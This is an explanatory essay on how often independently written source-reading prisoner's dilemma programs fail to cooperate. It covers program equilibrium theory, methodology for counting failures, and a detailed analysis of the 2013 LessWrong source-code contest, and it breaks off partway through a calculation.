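# How often independently written cooperative programs fail to cooperate: the evidence and its limits

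## Why two programs that both want to cooperate can fail

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this kind at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story of two arrested suspects that gave the game its name. The payoffs vary between authors, but a common set is 5, 3, 1 and 0, which *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) calls traditional. The table lists player 1's payoff first.

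| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting gives player 1 more in both cases, so game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperation. The same is true for player 2, so two players who follow this reasoning both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. Players who meet many times can respond to a defection in the next round, but the one-shot game has no next round.

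In a source-reading game, also called a "program game" or "open-source game" in the research literature, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing a move directly. Each program receives the other's source code (the text a programmer writes) and then outputs a move. The payoffs stay the same, but the argument for defecting no longer holds. It assumed that player 2's move would stay fixed if player 1 switched from cooperating to defecting. Here, a change in player 1's program can change player 2's move, because player 2's program reads it.

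An author can still submit an unconditional cooperator, a program that cooperates with every opponent, but it scores 0 whenever the opponent defects. An author who wants to score 3 without risking 0 has reason to write a conditional cooperator instead, a program that cooperates or not depending on what it finds out about its opponent.

### Three ways to write a conditional cooperator

The oldest method for getting programs to cooperate compares their texts. Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) builds on John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Its program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the two submitted texts are identical and defects otherwise. Two players who both submit it get 3 each. If one player instead submits a program with any other text, the other player's program defects, and the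 player who switched gets at most 1. Neither gains by switching, so the pair is an equilibrium of the game of choosing programs, which Tennenholtz named a program equilibrium. R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had each described such a program in the 1980s.

The next method looks for a proof. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove, in a formal system of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. Because a machine can check a formal proof line by line, a working version of FairBot can go through every possible text up to some length, test whether any of them proves the claim, and defect if none does. Such a program never cooperates with a defector, as long as the proof system proves only true things. Spelling and layout no longer matter, since the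 proof concerns what the opponent does, and Barasz and colleagues point out that two FairBots written in different programming languages still cooperate. However, proving anything about the output of an opponent such as a large neural network may be impossible, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*.

A third kind of program runs the opponent and copies what it does. In the simplest version, two such programs never finish, because A runs B, which runs A, and so on. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this loop by having the program cooperate immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, the program simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation either stops, with probability ε, or starts another, so the chain averages about 20 steps for ε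 = 0.05. The last simulation always cooperates and every earlier one copies it, so both players get 3. A program that always defects averages only 1.2 against one of them, because it gets 5 in one game out of twenty and 1 in the rest.

### One changed variable name

Suppose Ana and Ben have never spoken. Both have heard of the text-comparing program, both want the 3 and 3 outcome, and each writes a version of it. In the code below, MY_SOURCE stands for the program's own full text.

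```
# Ana's program
def move(opponent):
    return "C" if opponent == MY_SOURCE else "D"

# Ben's program
def move(other):
    return "C" if other == MY_SOURCE else "D"
```

Ana's program compares Ben's text with its own. The texts differ in the first line, where Ana typed "opponent" and Ben typed "other", so the program returns D. Ben's program makes the same comparison and also returns D. Ana and Ben get 1 each.

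Neither author made a programming error. If Ana had tested her program against a copy of itself, which researchers call self-play, it would have cooperated every time. The problem appears only in cross-play, when a program meets one that somebody else wrote. Trivial differences in how the code is written are enough to cause it. In an interview with Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld gives the examples of an extra space, or one author writing "if equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" where the other writes "if different, defect, else cooperate". Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between "incompatible cliques".

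Ana could loosen her test by adding a list of other texts that her program accepts, but she would have to see or guess Ben's text before submitting. She could also have her program ignore variable names and spacing. That would let these two programs cooperate, but hers would still reject Ben's if he had written its two branches in the opposite order. No general procedure can decide whether any two given programs always behave alike, so any such test will still miss some programs that behave like hers.

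Tennenholtz's equilibrium result is correct, but it does not help Ana and Ben. It shows that once two people have submitted matching programs, neither has a reason to switch programs. It does not explain how two strangers would come to submit matching programs, and his more general theorem makes that look harder, because a great many outcomes can be equilibria of this kind. Oesterheld gives the example of one player who always cooperates and another who cooperates only 60% of the time. With the payoffs above, the first player gets 1.8 on average and the second gets 3.8. The first player still has no reason to switch, because mutual defection would give only 1. Two people may therefore both want to cooperate but write programs that insist on different arrangements.

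### Two consistent solutions

Dropping the text comparison solves only part of the problem. Suppose both programs use the simplest conditional rule, "I cooperate if you do, and otherwise I defect". The rule prevents one program from cooperating while the other defects, but it allows both to cooperate or both to defect. Something other than the rule must determine which of these two outcomes occurs.

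In the proof-searching programs, the outcome depends on the claim that the search tries to prove. The reason is Löb's theorem, which states that for any statement P, if a formal system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", then it can prove P itself. Let P be "both FairBots cooperate". It follows from the two programs' code that if a proof of P exists and is short enough for the search to reach, each program will find that the other cooperates, and so both will cooperate. This is the premise of Löb's theorem, so a proof of P exists, both programs find it, and both cooperate.

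The argument works just as well for defection. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) compares a FairBot with a limit on proof length ("defect unless proof of cooperation") to its mirror image ("cooperate unless proof of defection"). Two copies of the mirror image, given enough room to search, defect on each other, even though the program cooperates by default and never defects on an opponent who cooperates. The copies are identical, so differences in wording can't explain the failure. P is now "both defect", a proof of P would make both programs defect, and a version of Löb's theorem for limited proof lengths shows that such a proof exists.

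Over several talks, Critch and colleagues asked a total of around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two programs would do if each defected unless it found a proof that the other would cooperate. After about five minutes of small-group discussion, roughly 95% guessed that the programs would find no proof and defect. In fact, they cooperate. These were informal polls about one puzzle, but they suggest that an author's intuition is a poor guide to what a program will do against another program.

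When a program that defects unless it can prove the other will cooperate meets one that cooperates unless it can prove the other will defect, the outcome is unsettled. Critch and colleagues conjecture that the first defects and the second cooperates. If they are right, two programmers who both hoped for the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3 would get 5 and 0.

For mimic programs, the choice between the solutions sits in the move that ends the chain of simulations. Oesterheld's version ends it by cooperating. Imagine a warier author who writes the same program but has it defect, with probability ε, when it stops the chain. Two copies of the wary version always defect on each other. The mixed pair can be worked out from two equations. Let a be the probability that Oesterheld's version cooperates and b the probability that the wary one does:

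a = ε + (1 − ε)b and b = (1 − ε)a

For ε = 0.05, this gives a ≈ 0.51 and b ≈ 0.49. Each program makes its own random draws, so the two moves are independent. Both programs cooperate in about a quarter of games, both defect in another quarter, and only one cooperates in the remaining half. When a language model judges strategies written in plain language, the judge chooses between the two solutions.

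### Different designs that do get along

Programs with different designs can still cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) examines which pairs of five designs from the literature do so. The text-comparing program fails to cooperate with any of the other four, which are FairBot, a variant of FairBot that tries to prove "if I cooperate, the opponent will too", a more demanding variant called PrudentBot, and the mimic program. Those four all cooperate with one another, provided their settings meet one condition.

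Two programs can fail to cooperate because their settings are incompatible, even if each setting seems reasonable by itself. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove two things: that its opponent will cooperate with it, and that its opponent would defect against an unconditional defector with probability at least θ. The second requirement is meant to stop it from cooperating with unconditional cooperators. The mimic cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise copies its opponent, so it defects against an unconditional defector with probability 1 − ε. If ε is 0.05 and θ is 0.9, the two programs cooperate. If θ is 0.99, the mimic's 95% defection rate is too low, so PrudentBot defects. The mimic then copies the defection in 95% of games and gets 0 in the other 5%, when it cooperates.

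Oesterheld calls his results reassuring, and for these four designs they are. But the designs come from a small group of researchers who built on one another's papers, and all four look for cooperation first. The proofs also mostly ignore limits on computing time. People who independently write cooperative programs may do none of these things.

### The question

Some pairs of programs intended to cooperate do so, and others don't. Given both programs, we can often use theory to predict the outcome. But we can't use it to predict how often pairs fail, because that depends on which programs people actually write. We therefore need to estimate the failure rate, which is the share of pairs that don't reach mutual cooperation when different people separately write programs intended to cooperate.

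If every failure is a mutual defection, a failure rate of f lowers each player's average payoff from 3 to 3 − 2f. At a 10% failure rate the average is 2.8, still far better than the 1 each player would get if both always defected. At 80% it is 1.4, so reading source code has gained the players very little. One-sided failures split the loss unevenly because the player who cooperates gets 0, and a cautious author may mind a few payoffs of 0 more than many payoffs of 1.

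The failure rate matters to anyone who lets a program act for them in dealings with other people's programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner have in mind AI agents that work for one person or firm, such as an assistant with access to someone's bank account or a procurement agent that negotiates supply contracts. Oesterheld gave Filan the example of a charity that uses an AI system to decide how much to give to other charities and publishes the code, so that others can condition their own giving on it. He added that publishing code will not suit everyone, since the owners of competing trading programs have good reason to keep theirs hidden. If the two sides can talk beforehand, the problem may not arise, because one can send the other a program for both to submit, and then even the crude text comparison works. The failure rate matters when the programs come from strangers, who may have written them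 years apart.

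## Deciding which programs count and what counts as a failure

Calculating the failure rate requires counting the pairs of programs written to cooperate and the pairs among them that failed. A contest's results table gives neither number directly, because entrants rarely record what they intended and a pair can fail in several ways.

Including one program that doesn't belong can change the failure rate a lot. Suppose six programs all cooperate with one another, which makes 15 pairs and no failures. Adding a seventh program that defects against all of them makes 21 pairs and 6 failures, so the rate rises from 0 to 29%. If the seventh program's author never wanted to cooperate, the correct rate is still 0.

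### Who was trying to cooperate

A researcher can classify a program as cooperative by its author's stated aim, by how it plays against itself, or by how it plays against an unconditional cooperator. Each test misclassifies some programs, as the examples of four invented authors show.

- Carla wants to cooperate with any program that would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. She types her two branches the wrong way round.
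- Dev wants to take 5 points from trusting programs. His program cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects on everything else.
- Elif expects some opponents to check how her program treats an unconditional cooperator before they cooperate with it. Her program cooperates with the standard one-line unconditional cooperator and defects on everything else, including the opponents that ran the check.
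- Femi wants to write a mimic program but forgets the rule that ends the chain of simulations.

| | Author's aim | Against a copy of itself | Against an unconditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Carla's program** | Cooperate | Cooperates | Defects |
| **Dev's program** | Exploit | Cooperates | Defects |
| **Elif's program** | Exploit | Defects | Cooperates |
| **Femi's program** | Cooperate | Never finishes | Cooperates |

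The stated aim best matches what the failure rate is meant to measure, but using it would include Carla's program even though it does the reverse of what she meant and would also cooperate with a program that always defects. Programmers may also state no aim or a false one, and Dev has an incentive to say that his program is friendly. In the comments under *Prisoner's Dilemma Tournament Results*, Alex Mennen's write-up of a source-reading contest he ran in 2013, one reader asked whether anyone had worked out each entry's intended strategy and checked the code against it. That check is easier in the experiments of Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, where a language model first describes its strategy in plain language and then writes the code. The experimenters also set the aims, telling some agents to maximise their payoff without deceiving or exploiting anyone, some to deceive where it helped, and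 some only to maximise their payoff.

The self-play test, which checks whether a program cooperates with its own copy, doesn't depend on what the author claims to have intended. An author who wanted cooperation and tested the program would probably have noticed if it defected against itself, although one entrant in 2013 did notice this and submitted the program anyway. The test includes Dev's program and excludes Femi's. No refinement of the test can exclude Dev's program without also excluding Ana's text-comparing program, because the two behave identically, and Dev and Ana could have written the same line of code with opposite aims.

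Some contests score self-play. Cornell University's *SOC3490 Evolution of Cooperation Tournament Results* gives the rules of a course contest in which every program also plays a copy of itself, and a commenter on the 2013 contest proposed the same thing as a sanity check. Scoring self-play is reasonable in a contest, but it makes self-play weaker evidence of intent because it gives exploiters a reason to add a line that recognises copies. Unscored self-play games, run after entries close, are more informative.

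Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner run 239 programs written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma against an unconditional cooperator, and call a program cooperative only if it cooperates in all ten rounds. This label suits their purpose, which is to test whether language models can predict a program's behaviour from its code, but it is a poor guide to intent. It would include Elif's program and exclude both Ana's and PrudentBot. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to defect against unconditional cooperators because they think FairBot wastes points by cooperating with them. Excluding PrudentBot removes pairs that cooperate, such as PrudentBot and FairBot, and so raises the failure rate.

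Chance also affects this test, because 85 of the 239 programs make random choices. A program with a 5% chance of defecting in each round would pass a ten-round test about 60% of the time, so distinguishing it from one that never defects takes repeated runs.

A program's stated aim should therefore decide whether it counts, wherever there is a credible record of that aim, and the other two tests should pick out programs that need a closer reading. Carla's program stays in the pool because the failure rate should reflect programmers' mistakes, but its failures belong on a separate line. Where nobody recorded the aims, it is best to give the failure rate under each of the two behavioural tests. Unconditional cooperators also need their own line. They can never end up in mutual defection, so a pool with many of them will look more compatible than its conditional cooperators are.

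### What counts as a failure

Mutual defection and one-sided defection are different problems. If both players defect, they lose 4 of the 6 points they could have shared. If only one defects, they lose only 1 point between them, but the defector gets the other 5.

Crashes and time-outs need their own category, because a program that returns nothing has neither cooperated nor defected. How to count them depends on the cause. One 2013 entrant reported that their program crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that used a particular command, because the command behaved differently in the contest's set-up than they had expected. That crash is little evidence about whether the two designs are compatible. But if two programs each finish against simple opponents and run out of time only against each other, the pairing caused the time-out, and it should be counted with the other failures.

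These choices can change the result a lot. Suppose that out of 100 pairs, 60 cooperate, 20 defect on each other, 12 have a one-sided outcome and 8 crash. The failure rate is 40% if everything short of mutual cooperation counts as failure, 35% if the crashed pairs are dropped from the sample, and 20% if only mutual defection counts. Anyone comparing two published figures needs to know which definition each one is based on.

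Programs that make random choices can get different outcomes each time they play. The mimic program and its wary variant from the previous section both cooperate in about a quarter of their games against each other, so the result of a single game would depend on luck. It is better to play many games and record the pair as failing about 75% of the time.

In a repeated game, the equivalent figure is the share of rounds in which both programs cooperate. Average payoffs can't replace it. Two programs that average 2.5 points each per round may have both cooperated in three-quarters of the rounds and both defected in the rest, or they may have taken turns exploiting each other in every round and never cooperated together.

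If the programs know how long the game is, even an author who values cooperation in every earlier round has a reason to defect in the last one, because nobody can punish it. When two programs cooperate until the last round and then both defect, their share of cooperative rounds is 90% in a ten-round game and 99% in a hundred-round game, although they behaved the same way. Leaving the last round out of the share and reporting it separately makes the two games comparable. All earlier rounds should still count. If a program defects in the second-to-last round because it expects a defection in the last, and its opponent responds by defecting even earlier, the cooperation they lose is a real failure.

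### What the contest rewarded

Many of the available programs come from contests, where people write programs to suit the prize rule. The most principled rule would pay entrants in proportion to the points their programs earn. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, Oesterheld calls this impractical because it pays people just for entering, and charging a fee to prevent that might bring the contest under gambling regulations. Organisers usually rank the entries by total score and reward the top ones instead.

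Under that rule, one entrant can gain from another's loss. Oesterheld imagines a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players occasionally get the chance to remove 100 points from their opponent's score without changing their own and without the opponent finding out. A player who cares about points has no reason to do this, which Oesterheld calls spite, but a player who cares about rank always should, and should even give up a few points for the chance, because the opponent might drop below them in the table.

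In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma with only two entrants, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both ties, so an author who only wants to win gains nothing by cooperating. With 21 entrants, moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation with one opponent adds 2 points to an entrant's score and an average of 0.1 to each of its 20 rivals, so the entrant gains 1.9 points on the average rival. This fits Oesterheld's guess that spite is relatively unimportant in the simple contests people have run so far, which offer few ways to hurt an opponent at little loss to oneself. But he notes that if only two entrants have a realistic chance of winning and their programs can recognise each other, the game between them is effectively zero-sum however many others take part.

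His remedy is to make sure that nobody is ranked against an opponent they play:

1. Split the entries into two groups, A and B, for example at random.
2. Play every program in A against every program in B, with no games inside either group.
3. Rank the programs in A among themselves, by the points they earned against B.
4. Rank the programs in B among themselves, by the points they earned against A.

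Lowering an opponent's score no longer improves anyone's rank, but the organiser gets less information. In a field of 40, each program meets 20 opponents (the post says 19) instead of 39, and the organiser sees 400 pairs instead of 780. The organiser could run the missing games afterwards to measure the failure rate. But if publishing those games let outsiders compile a single overall ranking that people respected, the incentive for spite would return. Oesterheld suggests publishing less about the scores, while admitting that this makes it harder to see which approaches are promising.

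The split does not prevent ordinary exploitation, since Dev can still collect 5 points from every unconditional cooperator in the other group. It also doesn't stop entrants from gambling, because when only the top places count, a 10% chance of a winning score can be worth more than a reliably good score. For forecasting tournaments, which have the same problem, *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) recommends a lottery in which better scores earn more tickets. If tickets increase too slowly with score, entrants have little reason to work hard, and if they increase too quickly, entrants will gamble again. No scale helps if entrants care more about being seen to win than about the prize.

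Entering a ranked contest is therefore weak evidence that someone wanted to cooperate. A better way to measure the failure rate is to ask explicitly for cooperative programs, as Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did in one of their three sets of instructions.

### Whether the designs were independent

Two programs are independent if neither author influenced the other and no common source shaped both designs. Several things commonly break this condition:

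- Authors start from the same tutorial or example program. Entries that adapt one example may cooperate because they share its code.
- Authors discuss strategy in public before the deadline. One 2013 entrant read the comments, saw more interest in enforcing cooperation than in exploiting weak programs, and submitted an unconditional cooperator for that reason.
- One person submits several entries, or a group agrees on a design.
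- One language model writes every program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used a single model, Kimi-K2, for all their agents, and they caution that writing about strategy in its training data may have affected the code. Their agents also saw the opponent's previous program before rewriting their own. From the second version on, a second model acting as judge found no link to that program in only 9.9% of cases.

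Shared origins usually make programs look more compatible than programs written by strangers would be. They can also make them look less compatible, for instance if a popular tutorial contains a bug or if entrants study a public discussion to exploit the designs in it.

The practical answer is to group programs by origin and count pairs within a group separately from pairs across groups. Suppose three models write four programs each, which makes 66 pairs, 18 of them between programs by the same model. If all 18 cooperate and half of the other 48 fail, the overall failure rate is 36%, but the rate between programs by different models is 50%. The second figure is the relevant one for independently written programs. Because the pairs are not independent of each other, 66 of them also provide less information than 66 independent observations would, so the margin of error is wider.

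### Checklist for the counts that follow

1. State how each program got into the pool: by its author's recorded aim, by self-play, or by its behaviour towards an unconditional cooperator. If there is no record of the aim, give the rate under both behavioural tests.
2. Keep programs with bugs if their authors meant to cooperate, and show how many failures come from them.
3. Give the rate with and without unconditional cooperators.
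4. Report mutual defection, one-sided outcomes, and crashes or time-outs separately before adding any of them together.
5. For programs that make random choices, use the share of many games, not the result of one.
6. For repeated games, use the share of rounds with mutual cooperation, and report the last round separately if the programs knew when the game would end.
7. Say what the authors stood to win, and whether they were ranked against the opponents they played.
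8. Note any shared examples, discussions, authors or models, and count pairs with a common origin separately.

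## Counting failures in the 2013 source-code contest

Alex Mennen's 2013 contest is a good place to start counting because 21 people or teams each wrote one program, from their own ideas, for a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Mennen ran it on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. He set the rules, ran the games and posted the results, though at least one later account credits the contest to Fallenstein, a co-author of *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*.

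### The rules

Each entrant submitted one function written in Scheme, a language in which a program is a list that other programs can take apart. Every program played one game against every other program and none against a copy of itself. In each game, each program received the other's source code and had 10 seconds to return C or D. Programs did not receive their own source code, so an author who wanted to simulate the opponent playing against their program had to write a quine, a program that can reproduce its own text.

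Mennen allowed one entry per person or team. He banned copying other people's code but let entrants describe their programs to one another. He also encouraged them to discuss before the deadline how to reach mutual cooperation. The top scorer won half a bitcoin, then worth about $50.

The payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0 instead of the 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier. A program that crashed, ran out of time or returned anything except C or D got the payoff it would have got by cooperating, and its opponent got the payoff for facing a defector. Mennen chose this rule so that nobody would gain by failing to answer or by making an opponent fail. The table lists the row program's payoff first.

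| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects | Opponent gives no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Gives no answer** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

With these payoffs, a program's total score is twice the number of opponents that cooperated with it plus the number of games in which it defected, so the totals alone provide a good deal of information. Each program played 20 games, so each would have scored 40 if all the programs had cooperated and 20 if all had defected.

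### The scores and the re-run

According to *Prisoner's Dilemma Tournament Results*, Margaret Sy won with 39 points, rpglover64 came second with 38, and an anonymous entrant called THE BLACK KNIGHT came third with 36. None of their programs looked at the opponent's code. Sy's defected with 80% probability, and the other two with 50%. Even the winner scored less than the 40 points everyone would have received if every program had cooperated.

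Each pair of programs played only one game, which is a small sample when several programs make random choices. Three entrants submitted the same unconditional cooperator, and the three copies scored 24, 26 and 28. When a commenter reran the whole contest 100 times, their average scores were within 0.06 points of one another.

The table follows the order of the re-run. The descriptions come from what entrants and commenters wrote about the programs, and a dash means nobody described the program in any detail.

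| Entrant | First run | Average of 100 runs | What the program did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | 33 | 37.08 | Cooperated only with unconditional cooperators |
| selbram | 34 | 36.15 | Mimic with a self-copy check |
| Margaret Sy | 39 | 34.95 | Random, 80% defection |
| BloodyShrimp | 34 | 34.37 | Mimic with a trap for other mimics |
| So8res | 33 | 32.93 | Long program with many special cases |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | 36 | 32.48 | Random, 50% defection |
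| rpglover64 | 38 | 32.03 | Random, 50% defection |
| caa | 32 | 31.06 | Tested opponents against simple programs |
| Billy | 27 | 29.62 | Named "Mimic--" |
| Devin Bayer | 30 | 28.75 | – |
| Watson Ladd | 27 | 28.53 | Checked how opponents treat an unconditional cooperator |
| itaibn | 34 | 28.42 | Random, with disguised code |
| Alexei | 25 | 27.21 | – |
| nshepperd | 25 | 26.55 | Crashed when simulating certain opponents |
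| HonoreDB | 23 | 26.43 | Tested opponents against a defector, then mimicked |
| CooperateBot | 24 | 26.12 | Unconditional cooperator |
| oaz | 26 | 26.10 | Unconditional cooperator |
| Sean Nolan | 28 | 26.06 | Unconditional cooperator |
| LEmma | 25 | 25.14 | – |
| skepsci | 24 | 24.94 | – |
| SlappedTogetherAtTheLastMinuteBot | 20 | 24.24 | Looked for certain words in the opponent's code |

The re-run shows how much luck had helped the random programs. Sy's program defected in 19 of its 20 games in the first run, when it would normally have defected in 16. That accounts for three of the four points by which Sy beat her long-run average. In the re-run, the two coin-tossers fell to sixth and seventh, and itaibn's program fell from joint fourth to twelfth. Four of the top five programs in the re-run examined their opponents, so the first result was poor evidence that reading source code is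 useless.

This result is no more encouraging for cooperation, though. Selbram's program, in second place, defected in every game of the first run. Quinn's program cooperated with the three unconditional cooperators and defected against everyone else. Quinn gave up 3 points by not exploiting those three, hoping to fool programs like Watson Ladd's that check how an opponent treats an unconditional cooperator. The totals imply that about two more opponents cooperated with Quinn's program than with selbram's. Their cooperation was worth 4 points, and subtracting the 3 Quinn gave up leaves roughly the 1-point gap between the two programs.

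The amount of cooperation barely changed between the two runs. The 21 scores add up to 617 in the first run and 619 in the re-run. Under Mennen's payoffs, each cooperative move adds one point to a game's combined score and each failure to answer subtracts one. If every program had always answered, programs would have cooperated in 47% of their moves to reach those totals.

### Sorting the entries

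To measure the failure rate, we need to remove programs that could not have been trying to establish cooperation with a like-minded opponent, and set aside the unconditional cooperators.

1. Four of the 21 entries played at random: those of Sy, rpglover64, THE BLACK KNIGHT and itaibn. That leaves 17.
2. Three were unconditional cooperators. That leaves 14.
3. Quinn's entry cooperated only with unconditional cooperators, so it would have defected against any conditional cooperator. That leaves 13.

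This count comes from the discussion, so checking the code that Mennen published might change how an entry or two is classified. Some of the 13 programs may not have been written to cooperate. *Prisoner's Dilemma Tournament Results* identifies at least one, BloodyShrimp's, as an attempt to take points from other mimics, and it does not explain the aims of several others.

### Mimic programs and their ranks

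Much of the discussion before the deadline was about mimic programs. The version described earlier ends its chain of simulations at random. So8res, whose entry came fifth in the re-run, proposed one that counts down instead.

A mimic of rank 0 always cooperates. A mimic of any higher rank simulates the opponent playing against a mimic one rank lower and copies the opponent's move. To do this, the program writes a copy of itself with the rank lowered by one and gives that copy to the simulated opponent.

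Two mimics of this kind always cooperate, whatever their ranks. For example, when rank 2 meets rank 3, the rank 2 program simulates rank 3 playing against rank 1. The simulated rank 3 simulates rank 1 against rank 2, that rank 1 simulates rank 2 against rank 0, and that rank 2 simulates rank 0 against rank 1. Rank 0 cooperates, and each program in the chain copies that move.

An opponent can exploit a mimic by guessing its rank exactly. Imagine a program that cooperates with ranks 0, 1 and 2 but defects against rank 3 and above:

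| Mimic's rank | What the mimic does | What the opponent does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Cooperates, because the opponent cooperates with rank 1 | Cooperates |
| 3 | Cooperates, because the opponent cooperates with rank 2 | Defects |
| 4 | Defects, because the opponent defects against rank 3 | Defects |

Both programs cooperate if the opponent guesses too high and defect if it guesses too low. So8res therefore suggested that mimics choose their ranks at random, for example from 3 to about 1,000, so that a guess would almost never be right.

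Counting down has a weakness that random stopping doesn't have. PrudentBot, for example, exploits unconditional cooperators and otherwise requires proof that its opponent will cooperate. It defects against rank 0, so rank 1 defects against it. It therefore defects against rank 1, so rank 2 defects against it too. This repeats at every rank, so the two programs defect against each other however high the rank is. So8res recommended ranks of at least 3 to leave other people free to exploit ranks 0 and 1, but this helps only an author whose program treats those two ranks as exceptions and cooperates from rank 2 up.

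The entrant nshepperd, who pointed this out, had considered a rule for exploiting unconditional cooperators. The rule would have gained 1 point from each of them, but it would also have made every low-rank mimic defect, losing 1 point each time. Nshepperd expected to meet more mimics than unconditional cooperators and dropped the rule, then regretted it when three unconditional cooperators entered.

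### The public tutorial

So8res's post explained step by step how to write the countdown in Scheme, included a code template, and invited others to join a group of mimics that would all cooperate with one another. Mennen's rules allowed this, since they banned copying code but not describing strategies, but it means the entries were not independent in the sense needed here. One reader complained at the time that giving away so many ideas would make the field more uniform.

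The tutorial influenced entries in opposite directions. Nshepperd designed a program to win cooperation from So8res's mimics. BloodyShrimp had already thought of a trap for mimics but considered it too risky, and used it only after the tutorial suggested there would be enough of them to make it worthwhile. Two of the three people who submitted unconditional cooperators said the strategies in the discussion had influenced them, one after running their own simulation. Counting So8res's own entry, public discussion influenced at least five of the 21 programs.

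A second shared source was the example in Mennen's rules, a rank 1 mimic that cooperates if its opponent would cooperate with a particular unconditional cooperator. BloodyShrimp found afterwards that most of the entries the program exploited ran simple tests like this one, although some entrants may have come up with the test themselves.

### How programs meant to cooperate ended up defecting

The clearest case is selbram's program, a mimic with an additional requirement that it cooperated only with opponents that could reproduce their own text exactly. HonoreDB worked this out from the code, and selbram confirmed it. Selbram wanted to exclude unconditional cooperators, random players and anything else that did not seriously simulate its opponent. But a program that copies itself often produces a slightly different text the first time, and identical texts only after that. A mimic with a countdown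 changes its text in every copy, so it would fail this test by design. Selbram's program never cooperated with any opponent in the first run. Selbram had expected many more mimics and many mutual cooperations.

The mistake did not hurt the author's ranking, because it turned a conditional cooperator into an unconditional defector, which was close to the best strategy in this field. A contest organiser who looked only at the scores would have had no reason to suspect a mistake.

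The crash mentioned earlier happened to nshepperd's program. To simulate opponents safely, it replaced Scheme's `eval` command, which runs a piece of text as code. Nshepperd did not realise that the replacement had to supply a default set of standard commands when the opponent's code did not specify one, so the program crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that called `eval` in the ordinary way. Most mimics have to run their opponent's code, so the bug affected the programs that nshepperd had hoped to cooperate with. Mennen apologised for not catching it in his tests, and nshepperd suggested that a future organiser publish the testing set-up in advance.

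HonoreDB's original program had bugs that appeared when it ran on a different system, so HonoreDB hurriedly cut it down and left out some safeguards. The shortened program simulated the opponent twice against a disguised unconditional defector, defected if the opponent cooperated both times, and otherwise acted as a mimic. Quinn's program waited 9 seconds before defecting, so simulating it twice took 18 seconds. HonoreDB's program therefore hit the 10-second limit and scored 0 instead of 1. Quinn had added the delay to lower opponents' scores, a spiteful tactic that ranked contests reward.

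BloodyShrimp deliberately caused failures with a trap for mimics that leave some of their code, such as a routine for choosing a rank, out of the copies they make. Such a mimic is longer than its copies, which are all the same length. BloodyShrimp's program recorded the opponent's length and defected if it changed during the simulation, so it defected against the original mimic. But when the mimic simulated the game to choose its own move, it supplied a copy of itself. The simulated BloodyShrimp program detected no change in length and cooperated, so the mimic cooperated too and got 0. BloodyShrimp reported that the trap produced many of these one-sided outcomes, but also some mutual defections.

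Several other programs set conditions that had little to do with whether the opponent would cooperate with them. The entry that came last in both runs cooperated with any program containing the word "quine", and with any program containing none of the words "quine", "eval" and "thread". The second rule made it cooperate with a one-line unconditional defector. According to BloodyShrimp's reading, caa's program checked whether the opponent would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator and, if so, copied the opponent's move against an unconditional defector. A well-designed conditional cooperator cooperates in the first case and defects in the second, so caa's program would defect against it.

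The program mentioned earlier that defected against itself also cooperated with an unconditional defector. Its author had noticed both faults before submitting it. Despite them, the program did not come last.

Some programs that would have failed to cooperate were never entered because nobody finished writing them. One commenter planned a program that would analyse the opponent's code and treat any language feature it couldn't handle as a sign of defection. Alexei's entry used a type of loop that this program couldn't have handled, so the program would have treated that entry as a defector. BloodyShrimp warned that such a rule would cause too many mutual defections in a field with many mimics. Scheme, the contest's language, also discouraged complicated programs. One entrant submitted an unconditional cooperator because they didn't know Scheme well enough to write anything more ambitious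 in the time available.

Commenters generally agreed on a wider cause. The people who had put in the most work had planned for opponents like themselves, but many of the programs they faced were very simple. BloodyShrimp agreed, but said the sophisticated entrants had expected simple programs and underestimated how many there would be. A program that can cooperate with a careful opponent may still be poorly suited to the opponents it meets.

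### What the scores imply about the other 13 programs

Mennen charted the outcome of each pair and linked to the chart from *Prisoner's Dilemma Tournament Results*, and the commenter who re-ran the contest linked to a file with statistics for each match-up. The posts give only total scores, which can't show who cooperated with whom but do limit how much mutual cooperation there could have been among the 13 programs left after the sorting.

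The calculation uses the averages from the re-run and initially assumes that every program always answered and that itaibn's disguised random program tossed a fair coin.

| | Cooperative moves per run |
|---|---|
| All 21 programs | 199 |
| Made by the 8 programs removed in the sorting | 97 |
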